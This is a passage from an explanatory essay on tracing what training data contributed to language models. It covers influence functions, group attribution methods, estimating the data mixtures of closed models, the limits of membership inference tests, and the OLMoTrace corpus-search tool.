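The selected examples evidently mattered, but not in the way the formula predicts. The study covers only fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can have a visible effect. The formula could work better or worse for pretraining.

Matlin and colleagues describe how researchers traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a dataset of web pages linked from Reddit. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by 10% at most. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Some documents had high influence scores because of a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless text, so whole documents were the wrong unit. When the researchers instead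 suppressed about 2% of individual tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

### From single documents to whole sources

Measuring Reddit's influence means scoring a huge group of documents, usually by adding up their individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain why this fails. In the river example, each copy has a removal credit of 0, so the sum predicts that deleting both will do no harm, but the model would then lose the fact. When both copies are added, the sum overestimates the benefit because it counts the same benefit twice.

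Their remedy is to keep one more term of the approximation. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star)$ be the push that document $i$ gives the parameters, and $u_S$ the sum of these over a group $S$. If $f$ is a loss, the estimated effect of removing the group is

$$\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. The first term is the ordinary sum of single scores. The second adds a contribution for every pair of documents, typically positive when both push the model in similar directions. In six tests against real retraining, this ranked the effects of removing groups substantially better than the plain sum did. But the largest model in those tests was a small image classifier.

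In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) apply a similar idea to pretraining. Their method gives each document a relevance score, adds up the scores in a subset, and adjusts the total for overlap between documents. To test it, they trained many 50-million-parameter models on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text and compared predicted with actual performance. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for the best earlier method and 0.051 for keyword search, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

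That doubles the previous best but is still far from reliable. After about six hours of preparation, though, GRASP can score 100,000 subsets in five seconds, so it may be useful for narrowing down which mixtures to try.

Another option is to make a model unlearn the whole group and see what changes. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) did this with image generators, comparing how well the original and the unlearned model explain a given picture. Judged against models retrained without each group, the method identified the most influential groups more reliably than measures of visual similarity did. On one dataset it was about 100 times faster than retraining. But groups such as the artistic styles and object classes it used are probably easier to separate than Wikipedia and the rest of the web. When Zhao and colleagues made Llama 2 unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles, for instance,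 it also got much worse at predicting the physics articles.

Given this record, Matlin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it describes, and text that helped a model in the past may no longer help it. They propose using attribution to find a general property of helpful text, turning that property into a filter, and testing the filter on a new corpus. The filter should outperform less compute-intensive ones when total compute is equal, including the compute used to find the property.

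This is a position paper with no experiments. Its proposal seems right to me as a standard for developers, mostly because it would expose methods that produce only plausible stories. But it doesn't replace the historical question of what a piece of writing did in one particular training run, which somebody who wants payment for their writing needs answered. A property could also be the true explanation of a behaviour and still make a poor filter.

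### Comparing models with secret corpora

All of these methods need the training text, and most also need the model's parameters. Outsiders have neither for the main commercial chatbots. They could try comparing released models instead. If one company has a licence for Reddit's data and another doesn't, the difference between their chatbots might show the effect of Reddit's data.

But the difference between models A and B on any measure is a sum of many effects:

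$$f_A-f_B=\Delta_{\text{Reddit}}+\Delta_{\text{other text}}+\Delta_{\text{size and design}}+\Delta_{\text{post-training}}+\Delta_{\text{seed}}+\dots$$

A single measurement of a model's behaviour can't separate the effects of five or more unknown factors. Comparing many models is of limited help because the differences between them tend to occur together. For example, a company that can afford a Reddit licence can probably also afford a larger model and more post-training. For most models, outsiders also can't tell how much of the training text came from Reddit, because developers rarely document which domains they used.

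Researchers can try to estimate the mixture from what a model writes, as Luo and colleagues did with LLMSurgeon. To correct for the classifier's mistakes, they start from $C_{ij}$, the average probability that the classifier gives to source $j$ when the text really comes from source $i$. If $\pi$ is the true mixture of the output, the average classification $\bar p$ should be

$$\bar p\approx C^\top\pi$$

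and the method looks for the mixture that fits best. This assumes that the list of sources is complete and that the model's imitation of a source looks like the source itself.

This correction is unreliable for small sources. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of Wikipedia text and mislabels 5% of other text as Wikipedia. If Wikipedia makes up 0.1% of the output, the classifier will label 5.085% as Wikipedia, nearly all of it by mistake. If the mislabeling rate is actually 6% but the researchers assume 5%, they will estimate Wikipedia's share at 1.3%, about thirteen times the true figure.

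The estimates also get worse as the categories get finer. Their overlap with the documented mixture was only 62% to 66% for the 17 parts of The Pile and 30% for 87 programming languages.

A model's vocabulary, which many developers publish, is another clue to its training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) estimates the mixture of training data from the numbering of the tokens, and finds that the shares of languages are easier to predict than the shares of domains. One reason is that the same domain label can cover different text in different corpora. Estimating the shares of English Wikipedia and English Reddit is the harder kind of problem, because they differ in domain rather than language. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, suggests that such methods may give a rough profile of a closed model's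 data, which seems fair.

### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

It is hard even to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Membership inference tests look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, such as whether it predicts the text unusually well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried these tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on The Pile. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. The corpus is so large, and the model goes through it so few times, that a single text leaves little trace. Texts outside the corpus can also overlap with texts inside it, as when a comment quotes a Wikipedia article, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

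The tests work better on collections of text than on single passages. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) combined weak signals from many paragraphs and had some success with whole documents and sets of documents. It should therefore be easier to detect that a company trained on an entire subreddit than on one comment. Stronger tests for single texts exist, but they require training many reference models to compare with the model being tested. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov et al., 2025) applied this approach to models with up to a billion parameters, which is still small.

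Even a test that seems to work can't prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Suppose a Reddit user finds that a chatbot's underlying model predicts their comments very well. To show that this isn't a coincidence, they would need to know how often models that weren't trained on the comments predict them just as well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can know this, because finding out would require a copy of the model trained without those comments.

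A planted string avoids the problem. If the user had picked one of 1,000 random strings and posted it, a model that never saw the post would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that string as the most likely of the 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks in the text, and getting the model to reproduce the text, as sound evidence.

A model can also reproduce a text without having trained on the original. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that someone who already has a text can build a fine-tuning set out of short fragments, so that a model recites the text without having trained on a long stretch of it. More commonly, a model may recite a paragraph of Wikipedia because it trained on sites that copied the paragraph. The content was then in the corpus, but the recital doesn't establish which copy the model trained on.

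And none of these tests measures influence. A model can train on a comment and learn next to nothing from it.

### Searching an open corpus

Tracing is easier when the developers publish everything. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

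The tool is fast because the corpus is sorted in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the longest match for any part of an answer is next to where that part would go in the list. The tool keeps matches that are long or contain unusual words, shows up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by keywords. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found web pages with the same words. In another, a line in a story matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

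Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that a match doesn't mean the document caused the output. In the river example, the tool only finds matching text. Counting the matches from Reddit wouldn't show how much Reddit contributed to the output either, because when a sentence has been widely copied, the tool displays only ten of its matches, picked at random.

OLMoTrace also struggles when wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15, because each new name interrupts the match.

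Tracing may find little training text that matches a model's opinions and judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found low overlap with the training text in every language tested. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision, though the decision is presumably much shorter.

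Still, a search like this is a good way to find candidate sources. If a model gives odd advice and the tool finds the same advice in a few hundred Reddit threads, researchers can remove those threads, repeat part of the training and see whether the advice changes. With an open model, they can also find and remove rewordings, which the river example shows is necessary.
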